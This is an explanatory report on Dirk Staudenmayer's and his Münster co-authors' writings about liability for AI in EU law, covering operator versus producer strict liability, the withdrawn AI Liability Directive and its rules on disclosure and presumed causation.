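# Dirk Staudenmayer's writings on liability for AI in Europe

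## Who is Dirk Staudenmayer, and what has he written on liability for AI?

Dirk Staudenmayer is a lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the institution that proposes European Union (EU) legislation. He has written, partly alone and partly with two professors at the University of Münster in Germany, about who should pay when artificial intelligence (AI) injures someone or damages their property. This could be the system's manufacturer or its operator, meaning the person or firm that runs it and benefits from it. If neither is liable, the victim bears the loss. The question belongs to private law, mainly tort law, which covers harm between people even if they have no contract with each other. The EU has largely left tort law to its member states, but from 2017 onwards its institutions considered common rules for AI. Staudenmayer took part in that work as an official and published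 on it as a scholar.

Staudenmayer studied law in Germany and France and took a doctorate at the University of Bonn with a thesis on EU competition law. He has held management posts at the Commission since 1994, some of them in financial services and consumer policy. For more than a decade he headed the contract law unit of the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers, the Commission's justice department. In March 2023 he took over another unit there, which he still led in June 2025, according to *Digitalisation of Justice* (2025), the Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht's announcement of his lecture in Bonn. The unit's English name is "Digital Transition and judicial training", according to *Judicial training and digitalisation*, slides by one of its team leaders, Postulski (2024). Staudenmayer is also an honorary professor at Münster, a title German universities give to practitioners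 who teach alongside their main job.

His co-authors at Münster are Sebastian Lohsse, a professor of Roman law, civil law and European private law, and Reiner Schulze, a professor of German and European civil law. In their introduction to the conference volume *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) note on the first page that they express only their personal opinion and do not bind the Commission. Officials who publish routinely add such a note. The introduction is therefore not a preview of Commission policy, and Staudenmayer's own views can't be inferred from the Commission's later proposals.

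As an official, Staudenmayer may have helped draft the AI Liability Directive (AILD), so when he explains the proposal he may be explaining his own work. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to make fault claims over AI easier to prove, and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. On 25 October 2021, eleven months before the proposal, Staudenmayer spoke at a conference in Prague, the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Autonomous Vehicles and AI* (2021). The Academy introduced him there as someone who "is involved in drafting European legislation on AI liability", and he headed the contract law unit at the time.

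The justice department's "digital transition" unit, which he has led since 2023, evidently dealt with the file as well. Its deputy head, Ioana Mazilescu, explained the coming withdrawal to a committee of the European Parliament in February 2025, according to Sasdelli in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Staudenmayer worked on the legislation, but neither source shows which provisions he wrote or argued for inside the Commission.

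### Fault, strict liability, product liability and the burden of proof

Lohsse and two colleagues begin their introduction with a farm pump, to show how far AI will reach into the economy. Farmers once drove their pumps by muscle and later connected them to the electricity grid. Now they can connect them to the cloud, where AI works with sensors in the field to decide which plants to water, how much water to use and when to buy it cheaply. The pump can also illustrate the legal problem. Suppose the AI wrongly assesses the soil one night and the pump floods a neighbour's cellar.

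The neighbour might sue the farmer under fault liability, which arises only if the defendant intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian while reading a phone is liable, unlike a careful cyclist whom a sudden gust throws off course. The test is easy to apply to a farmer who forgot to switch off an old pump, but much harder when the farmer bought a reputable smart pump and installed every update.

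Strict liability does not depend on fault, so the farmer's care would make no difference. In many countries the keeper of a car must compensate an injured pedestrian even if the brakes failed without warning a week after a service. Lohsse and colleagues trace this kind of liability to the industrial revolution. Until then, with very few exceptions, the law had made people pay only for harm that was their fault. When sparks from steam trains endangered the fields and forests along the tracks, legislators introduced liability regardless of fault. They later did the same for cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations, and added compulsory insurance, upper limits on compensation and public funds. But many legal systems limit strict liability to specific dangers named in a statute, so the neighbour cannot count on it for a pump.

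That leaves the manufacturer, who under product liability must pay for damage that a defective product causes, without proof of fault. If a badly made switch makes a kettle set a family's kitchen alight, the family need not show that anyone at the factory was careless. The EU harmonised these rules in the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985, and replaced it with a new directive in 2024. The family must still prove that the kettle was defective, which under the PLD means that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is unclear what safety people are entitled to expect of a pump that makes its own decisions. Lohsse and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about the 1985 text. It defined products as movable things, so a programmer's faulty code might not count as a product.

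Whichever route the neighbour chooses, much will depend on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the facts stay unclear. Generally, each side must prove what it asserts. A customer who slips in a supermarket has to show that the floor was wet and that the staff should have dried it. If nobody saw the puddle and the camera was off, the customer loses, even if the puddle was there. Legislators can soften this rule with a rebuttable presumption, which treats a fact as proved until the other side disproves it.

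According to Lohsse and colleagues, two features of the new technology make these liability rules harder to apply. One is autonomy, which means that a self-learning system may act or fail to act in ways that people cannot necessarily predict. After a season of learning, the pump no longer behaves as it did when it left the factory, and even its operator may be unable to foresee what it will do next, which is why lawyers call such systems "black boxes". This is a problem for fault liability, since it is hard to blame people for failing to prevent what they could not foresee. It is also a problem for product liability if the harmful behaviour developed only after the sale.

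The other feature is the complexity of the Internet of Things, the network of connected devices, sensors and services to which the pump belongs. The sensor may have sent a wrong reading, the weather service may have sent a wrong forecast, or the software may have drawn the wrong conclusion from correct data. Each firm can blame the others. Lohsse and colleagues warn that in such a system it may be "difficult, if not impossible" to establish the cause of the damage. The neighbour whose cellar got wet would struggle to do so without access to anyone else's records.

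AI makes only some liability cases harder. If a valve cracks in a smart pump, the questions are the same as for an ordinary pump, and the old rules deal with them. The hard cases are those in which the system worked as its makers built it to and still did harm, or in which nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Lohsse and colleagues want the law to settle such cases for economic as much as moral reasons. Firms that make or use smart goods need to know which risks they run and how far to insure against them. Users will not accept the technology unless they can expect fair and fast compensation when something goes wrong. Lohsse and colleagues add that, after recent accidents, not even the strongest supporters of AI still argue that it will eliminate accidents.

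### The writings and the EU debate, 2017 to 2024

The 2019 introduction came out of a debate that Lohsse and colleagues date to January 2017, when the Commission discussed liability for autonomous systems in a policy paper on the data economy. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions robotics and AI were expected to raise over the next ten to fifteen years. The resolution drew a great deal of political and media attention, but Lohsse and colleagues attach particular importance to a less noticed event in October 2017, when the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI.

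On 12 and 13 April 2018, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer devoted the fourth of their "Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy" to liability for robotics and in the Internet of Things. Twelve days later, on 25 April, the Commission published its policy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* together with a staff paper on liability for emerging digital technologies. It had also set up an expert group with two branches, one to examine the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985 and the other to examine liability for new technologies as a whole.

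The colloquium volume appeared in 2019. Eleven contributions follow the introduction, including chapters by the tort scholars Gerhard Wagner, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti and Gerald Spindler. The thirteen-page introduction sets an agenda for others and contains more questions than answers. Still, the three authors lean towards strict liability for operators alongside the liability of producers, and they think that carefully readjusted traditional concepts will probably suffice. The full text is open to anyone online and is the easiest place to check claims about Staudenmayer's position.

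His next relevant publication, which he wrote alone, concerns contracts. On 20 May 2019 the EU adopted two directives, one on the supply of digital content and services and the other on the sale of goods. In *The Directives on Digital Contracts*, published in the *European Review of Private Law*, Staudenmayer (2020) explains their rules on the quality consumers may demand and the remedies they have if they do not get it. He pays special attention to two new concepts, "data as counter-performance", where a consumer provides personal data instead of paying a price, and "goods with digital elements", such as a watch that cannot work without its software.

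In the article, he presents the directives as the first steps in adapting European private law to the digital economy, which implies that more would follow. Contract law can help only some of the people affected by a faulty product. It helps a buyer whose smart pump fails to water the field, but not a neighbour whose cellar the pump floods, because the neighbour has no contract with the seller.

Meanwhile, the EU moved towards legislation on liability. In November 2019 the new-technologies branch of the expert group reported that national laws gave victims of the new technologies at least basic protection, but that the complexity and opacity of AI might leave some of them without compensation they deserved. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament called for an EU regulation on liability for the operation of AI systems. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024.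 The Act sets safety and conduct duties for AI systems but gives victims no claim for damages. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability, the AILD and a revised PLD.

Seven weeks later, on 17 and 18 November 2022, the Münster series returned to the subject with a colloquium, the University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022), which its organisers billed as the first expert event on the two proposals. Staudenmayer gave the opening talk, on the Commission's initiatives on AI liability. The closing panel included representatives of the German justice ministry, the German insurers' association and the European consumer organisation BEUC. BEUC's representative, Frederico Oliveira da Silva, later called the AILD "an obstacle course for consumers" in the title of a written contribution.

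That contribution appears in the next volume, *Liability for AI* (2023), edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer. The three editors again wrote the opening chapter together, and its title presents liability for AI as "a new chapter" in the adaptation of European private law to the digital transition. In the same year, Staudenmayer alone published the article "Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz" ("Liability for Artificial Intelligence") in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW 2023, pp. 894–901), a weekly read by German practitioners and academics. Both texts appeared while the AILD was still before the Parliament and the member states, and before the EU adopted the new PLD in October 2024.

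Later scholars have cited the 2023 chapter for its broad view of EU digital regulation. Clemens Danda, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center's institute for AI safety, cites it in the first footnote of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a collection on the new PLD by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025). Danda credits Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer with describing liability reform as a "third wave" of digital regulation, after contract law and data law. The citation does not cover their views on any particular liability rule.

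Staudenmayer's publications also fit the image of three waves. He co-edited all seven volumes of the Münster series, which move from contracts for digital content to the trade in data and "smart products", and then to liability. Danda also cites his 2024 NJW article on the place of the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected devices, within European digital private law. In that article, the latest in this line of work, Staudenmayer returned from liability to data.

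## Should the producer or the operator of an AI system be liable?

Lohsse and colleagues consider the most fundamental question about the new rules to be who should be liable for which risk. Of the producer and the operator, they lean cautiously towards holding both liable. Early in their 2019 introduction, they call it "far from sure" that strict liability is a suitable way to deal with the risks of AI.

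### The case for making operators liable

Making producers liable was easier for the EU, which could update the existing Product Liability Directive. Strict liability for operators would have been new at European level, because it had developed mainly in national law and international agreements.

Lohsse and colleagues nevertheless think product liability is not enough on its own. A producer pays only for defects, but many of AI's risks depend on how, and how much, people use a system. If a company sends a delivery robot through a crowded shopping street all day, it will probably knock someone over sooner or later, even if it is as safe as anyone can currently make it. The injured pedestrian may be unable to point to any defect, in which case the producer owes nothing.

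The model is liability for cars, where lawyers generally accept that the user or operator needs to be strictly liable in addition to the producer. Lohsse and colleagues apply the same principle to driverless cars. They add that the danger changes after the sale because the system learns and because it relies on outside services, such as those that inform a self-driving car about the road, traffic and weather. Under the 1985 PLD, however, the producer was liable only for defects that already existed when it put the car on the market.

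Lohsse and colleagues find it "highly doubtful" that operators should escape liability on the ground that they cannot foresee what a self-learning system will do. In their view, operators create the increased risk by continuously running the system, and they benefit from doing so.

This answers the objection as stated. Foreseeability matters for fault liability but not for strict liability, as the example of the car with failed brakes shows.

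The reply does not show that operators should pay instead of producers, because producers also create the risk and profit from it. Lohsse and colleagues don't claim that it does, since they want operator liability to supplement product liability. But they leave open how operators and producers should share the cost.

The claim by Lohsse and colleagues that the operator has *increased* the risk is harder to defend. A farmer benefits from an ordinary pump too, and in many countries is not strictly liable for it. A special rule for smart pumps makes sense only if they are more dangerous, and they may well cause fewer floods than ordinary pumps, which farmers can forget to switch off. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the AILD, similarly warned that the law could become inconsistent if it imposed strict liability on the users of an AI technology but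 not on the users of a conventional one that did the same work. The argument from risk and benefit therefore needs evidence about each kind of system, and Lohsse and colleagues offer no accident figures.

### How strict, and for which systems?

A legislator who accepted the argument would still have to decide which systems to cover. Lohsse and colleagues compare a general clause, which would make operators liable for any AI system that poses a special danger, with separate rules for each sector. A general clause would cover new technologies without new legislation, and courts could apply it uniformly. But it is hard to say precisely how much danger is enough, and a loosely worded clause might extend strict liability to every use of AI in a smartphone.

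Sector-specific rules could build on existing rules for road traffic or medical products, where legislators already have experience. But the law would always lag behind the technology, because legislators need time to assess each new risk, debate it and pass a law.

The law could also provide a defence for producers or operators who had met every safety standard and installed every update. Lohsse and colleagues ask what the benchmark would be for a system whose bad behaviour nobody could foresee when it came onto the market, but they don't settle the question. If a farmer could escape liability by proving that he had done everything possible, the neighbour with the flooded cellar would face something close to fault liability, with the burden of proof on the farmer.

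Lawmakers must also decide which losses to cover. They might include death and injury but not property damage or purely financial loss, and they might allow claims by people but not companies. A threshold would exclude minor claims, and a cap would exclude damage above a certain amount. Both make the risk easier to insure, but a cap leaves those who suffer the greatest losses without full compensation.

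Lohsse and colleagues doubt that strict liability for self-driving cars, household robots and other mobile systems could survive without insurance, whether compulsory or voluntary. They also warn against rules that discourage firms from making smart products or customers from buying them. A farmer who is strictly liable for a smart pump but not for an old one has a reason to keep the old one, even if the smart one is safer, but affordable insurance would weaken that reason.

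They expect the existing legal tools to be enough: fault liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability, vicarious liability (liability for what someone else does, such as an employee), compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Probably none of these will be enough alone, so they recommend combining readjusted versions in layers, sector by sector. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to others. Whether the farmer must pay for the cellar, for example, would still depend on whether legislators chose to regulate agricultural machinery.

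### The Parliament's demand and the Commission's delay

The European Parliament gave a more definite answer in its resolution of 20 October 2020, which included a full draft regulation. It concentrated on operators because they control the risk and because victims often encounter them first. According to the European Commission's summary of the draft, in an annex to its assessment, operators of AI systems with a significant potential to cause random harm would be strictly liable and would have to take out insurance. An annex to the regulation would list these "high-risk" systems, but the Parliament left the Commission to fill in the list. For all other AI systems, operators would be liable for fault, which courts would presume unless the operator disproved it.

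The Parliament defined "operator" broadly. A "frontend" operator controls the use of the system, as the farmer does with the pump. A "backend" operator, such as a remote software company, continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. Wagner (2023) writes in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter* ("Product liability for the digital age"), an article in the German law journal *JuristenZeitung*, that the backend operator would usually have been the manufacturer. The draft therefore also covered many producers, and scholars disagreed about whether victims could sue them under both the draft and the PLD.

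In September 2022, the Commission instead made two proposals that tightened the rules for producers but did not make operators strictly liable. Its officials had compared three options, scoring each from minus five to plus five on six criteria.

| Option | Strict liability for operators | Total score | Estimated rise in liability insurance premiums per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ease the burden of proof | None | 24 | €5.35–16.1 million |
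| 2. Ease the burden of proof and add strict liability | At once, for professional operators of certain systems | 21 | €8.89–26.82 million, or €12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance |
| 3. Ease the burden of proof and review later | Decision postponed | 24 | €5.35–16.1 million |

Under the second option, strict liability would have covered systems that could often or severely harm the public, such as autonomous drones and vehicles. It would probably not have covered a stationary robot in a closed factory hall. The officials justified strict liability much as Lohsse and colleagues had, arguing that the operator decides on the use of the AI and benefits from it. This argument is common in tort law, and the officials cite the Commission's expert group for it, so the similarity is not evidence that Staudenmayer wrote the passage.

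The officials gave several reasons for waiting. Most of the systems in question were not yet on the market, so it was hard to define precisely which ones the law should cover. Making claims easier to prove might turn out to be enough. Insurers had too little accident data to calculate premiums. Businesses also resisted strict liability. In the public consultation, 59 of 84 business respondents opposed it as a minimum standard that member states could exceed, while 35 of 84 opposed a fully uniform version. Among citizens, 68 of 88 wanted the uniform version.

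Cost is very unlikely to have been decisive, because firms and individuals in the EU already pay more than €42 billion a year for liability insurance, and even the most expensive option would have added less than 0.1 per cent to that. According to the assessment, strict liability would have saved victims about €2,500 per case in the cost of proving their claims, compared with €2,000 under the other two options. These estimates are rough because the market barely existed at the time.

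The scores are weak evidence too. The second option lost one point each for legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, and the officials awarded the points themselves. The economic study they had commissioned supported packages that combined easier proof with strict liability for certain systems. As the assessment acknowledges, the study did not examine easier proof on its own, the option the Commission then proposed.

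The remaining choice was between the first and third options, which had the same immediate effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, told the officials that the two seemed identical in substance. The officials kept the third, mainly to acknowledge the Parliament's wish for strict liability and the support for it outside business. The AILD would therefore have required the Commission to examine strict operator liability five years after the deadline for member states to implement the directive. The Commission withdrew the AILD in 2025, which also ended that plan.

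The objection about timing has some force against the Parliament's draft, which required a list of dangerous systems before most of them existed. It is weaker against the gradual, sector-by-sector approach of 2019, because legislators could have started with vehicles and drones and added other systems as they appeared. The officials themselves had designed the second option around a list that the Commission could update.

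### Producer, operator or a single responsible party

Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, welcomed the Commission's shift towards producer liability and wanted it to be permanent. He argues that if liability is supposed to prevent accidents, it should fall on the party that can make the system safer. The driver of an ordinary car controls its speed and direction, but the person in an autonomous car can't influence either. The manufacturer designed the system and can keep improving it through updates.

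Operators can still reduce accidents by using the system less, but Wagner replies that manufacturers could encourage this by charging heavy users more. Operators would also remain liable for their own fault, for example if they ignored the instructions. He therefore opposes holding operators strictly liable, and he worried that the AILD's review clause might revive the idea.

His argument exposes a weakness in the Commission's second option. The officials exempted consumers from strict liability because consumers typically have little or no influence on how a highly autonomous system works. But the same is true of many professionals, such as a farmer who buys a smart pump for his business and can't reprogram it any more than a consumer who buys one for the garden.

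But the reply about prices works only if manufacturers bear the cost of the accidents. Under product liability they pay only when a product is defective, so they have no reason to include accidents without a defect in the price. Lohsse and colleagues wanted operator liability for these accidents. Courts could make producers liable for them by treating almost every harmful decision of an AI system as a defect. Product liability would then in effect be strict liability, and producers would pay even when the danger came mainly from where or how the system was used.

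The disagreement is partly about the purpose of liability. Wagner asks who can prevent the next accident, while Lohsse and colleagues also ask who should bear the loss from accidents that nobody could reasonably prevent. They have the better case on the second question, at least when the victim is a bystander who gains nothing from the system. German law already follows their view on cars. Wagner himself reports that a 2021 reform removed any doubt that the keeper of an autonomous car is strictly liable. In 2022 the civil law section of the Deutscher Juristentag, a large congress of German lawyers, voted to tighten the liability of both producers and operators.

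*Liability for AI*, a 2023 volume in the University of Münster series, continued the debate. The law professors Christiane Wendehorst and Georg Borges contributed to the volume, which includes chapters on operator liability that go beyond the choice between fault and strict liability. One subject is vicarious liability, under which an operator could be liable for an AI system roughly as an employer is for an employee. A hospital that replaced a technician with software could then still be liable even if no human had made the mistake. Another subject is liability for operators who fail to comply with their legal duties. This would be narrower and would not help a pedestrian knocked over by a correctly operated robot.

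In July 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the AILD, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee revived the idea of strict operator liability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, to prevent national laws from diverging. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*, he concludes that neither the revised PLD nor the AILD deals adequately with the risks of such systems.

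A single responsible party is attractive because victims know whom to sue. Bertolini had proposed something similar in a 2020 study for the Parliament. According to European Sources Online's summary, he wanted to hold strictly liable whoever could best control and manage the risk, as a "single entry point for litigation". That party could sometimes be the producer. This partly answers Wagner's objection, because the law would not automatically choose whoever is using the system.

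A single defendant need not bear the whole loss. The Commission's officials had described how an operator's insurer could compensate the victim and then recover the money from the producer of a defective system. The producer could in turn claim against the developer of a faulty component. The victim would not have to work out what caused the damage, and producers would still have an incentive to make their systems safer. But the insurer would have to prove the defect. If there was none, the loss would stay with the operator and the insurer, which is where Lohsse and colleagues would put it.

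Like Bertolini, the Parliament's research service had wanted more than the Commission proposed. In September 2024 it criticised the Commission for not analysing the possible options sufficiently, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. It recommended a broader directive that included strict liability, judging by the headline of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

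By October 2026, the politicians who wanted new rules were talking mainly about producers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability act in a debate in the Parliament. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison suits a system that fails because its maker built it badly, but it is less helpful for the delivery robot in the crowded street, which injures someone even though it has no defect.

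## How should a victim prove that someone's fault caused the harm?

In 2019 Lohsse and colleagues left open whether victims of AI should have to show a defect or wrongful conduct at all, and who should have to prove what when the system is a black box. Contributors to their volume differed on the second question. According to Hacker's *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Gerald Spindler wanted the law to make both fault and causation easier to prove, while Miquel Martín-Casals was more reserved about doing so for causation. Because the AI Liability Directive left out strict liability for operators, most people harmed by an operator's AI would still have had to prove fault.

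In an ordinary fault claim, the victim must prove the damage, the defendant's breach of duty and a causal link between the two. When an AI system is involved, the victim must show that the breach influenced the system's output, meaning what it decided, recommended or did, and that the output caused the damage. The second link is often visible, for example when a robot runs into someone, but the first is inside the software. In its proposal for a directive, the Commission warned that victims might find this first link "excessively difficult" to prove. It wanted them to have the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies.

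A working group of the German state justice ministries offered a good argument for changing only the rules of proof. On 29 November 2022 it discussed the AILD with Staudenmayer, who represented the Commission's justice department. The following March, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ (2023), in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, argued that the typical features of AI mainly make it harder to find out what caused an accident, rather than making AI more harmful. If that is right, easier proof fits the problem better than strict liability. The group had already opposed new forms of strict liability in 2019, so its view is no evidence that Staudenmayer persuaded it. The argument is hard to reconcile with the claim by Lohsse and colleagues that operators of self-learning systems create an increased risk.

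Staudenmayer's 2023 article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* addresses which victims could have used the new rules. The Munich lawyer Egner (2024), in *Blick in die Zukunft*, cites page 896 for the point that the AILD would have covered claims against the German state for its officials' misconduct. Egner also cites that page on fault before a contract is concluded, as when a shop's cleaning robot injures a customer who has not bought anything yet. German law treats such claims as close to contract, which could have excluded them from a directive on non-contractual liability. But EU law classes them as non-contractual, and both Staudenmayer and Egner conclude that the AILD would have applied.

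Neither point concerns causation, and Egner cites Staudenmayer in agreement. The main objections to the AILD's rules on proof are aimed at the Commission's text, not at Staudenmayer by name.

The 2023 University of Münster volume has a part on the burden of proof and causality, in which the law professor Herbert Zech discusses the two halves of the causal link separately. Hacker notes that Zech had already called for easier proof of fault and causation in an expert report for the 2022 Deutscher Juristentag.

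### The robot in the unmapped street

In an invented example, a delivery robot counts as a high-risk AI system, and its instructions for use allow it to drive only in streets it has already mapped. To save time, the delivery company sends the robot down an unmapped street, where it fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks her wrist.

Without the AILD, she can prove the collision and the injury with witnesses and a doctor's report. Proving the company's fault is harder, because the company has the instructions and the record of the robot's route. Even with both documents, she must show that the missing map led to the collision. The company could reply that the robot might have failed to detect her in any street. To refute this, she would have to explain how the software interpreted the robot's camera images, and she would lose if the court remained unsure.

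Her prospects would depend partly on the country. Egner points out that German courts already make it easier to prove a manufacturer's fault, because outsiders can hardly see into its business. But she is suing the company that ran the robot, not its manufacturer.

| What the pedestrian needs to establish | Without the AILD | With the AILD |
|---|---|---|
| The company breached a duty of care | She must prove it, perhaps without the company's records | She must prove it, but a court can order the company to hand over records. If the company disobeys, the court presumes the breach |
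| The breach influenced what the robot did | She must prove it, probably with a software expert | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely. The company can disprove it |
| What the robot did injured her | She must prove it | She must prove it |
| The extent of her losses | She must prove it | She must prove it |

If the company had followed the instructions and taken every other reasonable precaution, the AILD would not have helped her, because she would have had no fault to prove.

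### Getting hold of the evidence

Under Article 3 of the AILD, the pedestrian could have sought the company's records even before suing, to find out whether she had a case. She would first have had to ask the company for them. If it refused, she could have applied to a court, provided she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then have ordered the company to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, and during a lawsuit it could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence. She could have obtained records from the robot's manufacturer too, but once she had sued the company, she would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get them from the company.

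The sanction applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages. If the company disobeyed the court's order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the company could have rebutted that presumption. Merely refusing the pedestrian's first request would not have counted against the company.

Article 3 covered only high-risk systems. The AI Act requires firms to keep records on these systems but gives victims no right to see those records, and the Commission did not want to impose similar paperwork on makers and users of less risky AI. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, considers this restriction the biggest problem with the disclosure rules, because systems outside the category can also do serious harm. He adds that the restriction saves firms little work, since the parallel proposal for a new PLD provided for disclosure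 about all products. This point is fair for manufacturers but weaker for operators, whom product liability does not normally cover. Hacker also reads Article 3 as applying to strict liability claims, but Article 1 of the proposal limits it to claims based on fault.

The requirement of a plausible claim is meant to protect firms from frivolous requests and from competitors seeking trade secrets. Hacker fears that it would also block many genuine victims, since claimants often fail to meet a similar threshold in EU discrimination law. He would require victims to show only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved, unless they compete with the defendant. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a doctoral thesis on liability for self-driving vehicles, thinks the threshold is already fairly low. He argues that victims must prove the damage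 but need only offer supporting arguments for the breach of duty. If courts agreed with Schwartz, Hacker's amendment would change little.

A more serious problem is that Article 3 covered only evidence "at its disposal", meaning evidence the defendant actually has. Suppose the delivery company had illegally failed to record the robot's route. Schwartz assumes that the presumption would then apply to a firm with inadequate records, but the text does not clearly support him. A careless firm might have been better off than one that kept complete records and refused to hand them over. Hacker proposes a simple remedy, extending the duty to evidence that the defendant is legally required to have.

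Disclosure also helps only those who can understand what they receive. Hacker points out that firms write the AI Act's documentation for regulators and technical experts, but victims, lawyers and judges are the ones who need it in court. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) uses technical case studies to illustrate how hard it can be for an expert to prove fault or a defect even if the defendant provides the documentation, training data and logs. The pedestrian would probably need only a route record and a page of instructions to prove the company's fault. It is much harder to prove that a developer was at fault in how it trained a system.

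Other critics thought that Article 3 asked too much of defendants. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, an analysis for the Freiburg think tank cep, accept that disclosure may prevent futile lawsuits. But they object that courts could order only the defendant's side to disclose evidence, which in their view violates the principle that both parties should have equal means in court. They would also have let each member state decide what happens when a defendant disobeys. The first objection isn't very persuasive in the robot case, because the company holds nearly all the technical evidence and the pedestrian has little to disclose beyond her medical records.

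Trade secrets were a further difficulty. Judges could have restricted access to documents and hearings, but the proposal left them to decide how much secrecy was justified. Schwartz expects victims would usually have prevailed, and doubts that firms could treat information as secret if the AI Act already required them to record it. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ found the AILD's graduated disclosure rules convincing, but expected national legislators to have trouble protecting secrets fairly.

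Egner worries that a claimant might bring a weak fault claim mainly to obtain documents for a contract dispute, to which the AILD did not apply. He therefore supports a proposal by two other German lawyers, Bomhard and Siglmüller, to bar claimants from using evidence in this way.

### Presuming the missing link

Article 4 dealt with the half of the causal link that lies inside the software. The court had to presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one, under three conditions:

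1. The victim has proved the fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The victim has proved that the output caused the damage.

The pedestrian could have met all three conditions. The company broke an instruction meant to keep people safe. The proposal gives a case much like hers as an example of likely influence, in which someone breaches a duty to keep a system within a certain area and the damage occurs outside it. Witnesses also saw the robot hit her. If the company had merely forgotten to file a document with the authorities, the presumption would not have applied, because that failure would not have caused the robot to overlook her.

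In the Commission's consultation, businesses opposed reversing the burden of proof, and the Commission insisted that it was not doing so. Hacker and the two cep analysts nevertheless describe the presumption as a reversal. Both descriptions are defensible. The burden of proof on the link between fault and output moves to the defendant once the conditions are met, but the victim must still prove the fault, the damage and the link between output and damage.

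Kullas and Harta criticise much else in the proposal but approve of this presumption. They consider it appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque, and they think the three conditions fairly balance helping victims with discouraging thoughtless claims.

What counted as fault would have depended on the system and the defendant. The manufacturer of a high-risk system would have been at fault only if it breached certain AI Act requirements, which concerned training data, transparency, human oversight, technical reliability and security, and prompt correction of problems. An operator would have been at fault if it ignored the instructions for use, failed to monitor or stop the system when necessary, or gave it irrelevant data. Breaches of other duties under national or EU law could also have counted against an operator.

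For systems that were not high-risk, any breach of a suitable duty of care was enough, but the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link. Private users had extra protection, so someone who bought a robotic lawnmower and simply switched it on would not have faced the presumption. In Hacker's example, an owner puts the mower on a gravel path, where it throws up a stone that hits a passer-by. The presumption could apply there because the owner has interfered with the conditions in which the mower works.

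A defendant with a high-risk system could also have avoided the presumption by showing that sufficient evidence and expertise were reasonably accessible to the victim for her to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped that this would encourage firms to keep good records and share them. Kullas and Harta object that defendants would find it very hard to prove what a claimant can find out, particularly without a right to demand evidence from her. They also find the meaning of "sufficient" and "reasonably" completely unclear. Hacker worries instead that courts might expect victims to hire expensive experts, although he thinks the proposal's aims count against this reading. The dispute is largely about who pays the expert. If the robot's logs contained enough evidence of how the missing map led to the accident, the pedestrian could prove the link without the presumption, but she would first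 have to pay someone to read them.

The presumption had another weakness, which Hacker illustrates with a fictional bank robbery. A bank's face recognition software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as the robber. The bank freezes her accounts, and she loses her home because she can't pay her bills. Nobody at the bank had checked the result, although the instructions presumably required human oversight. The bank could easily rebut a presumption that this fault had influenced the output, because any check would have come after the software had identified Ms Smith. Hacker argues that the court should instead presume that the lack of oversight caused the damage.

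The Commission would probably point to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which exclude cases where the AI only advises a person who then acts, because the victim can trace the damage to a human decision in the usual way. Hacker replies that it may be just as hard to prove what proper oversight would have achieved, since there are no settled standards for it. The difficulty varies by case. If a remote supervisor had been asleep while the robot approached the pedestrian, the video would show whether there had been time to press the stop button. It is harder to tell whether a bank employee would have noticed that two faces were different.

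### Rebuttal and the cost of proving fault

Once the presumption applied, the delivery company could have rebutted it, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. It might have proved that the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van so close to the robot that no robot could have stopped in time, even in a mapped street. Schwartz notes that the proposal did not settle how strong the rebuttal had to be when a court presumed a breach of duty. Hacker warns against letting defendants rebut the presumption of causation too easily. Almost every machine learning system makes some mistakes, so a company can always argue that the same mistake might have happened without any fault, and the presumption would be worthless if that argument were enough to rebut it.

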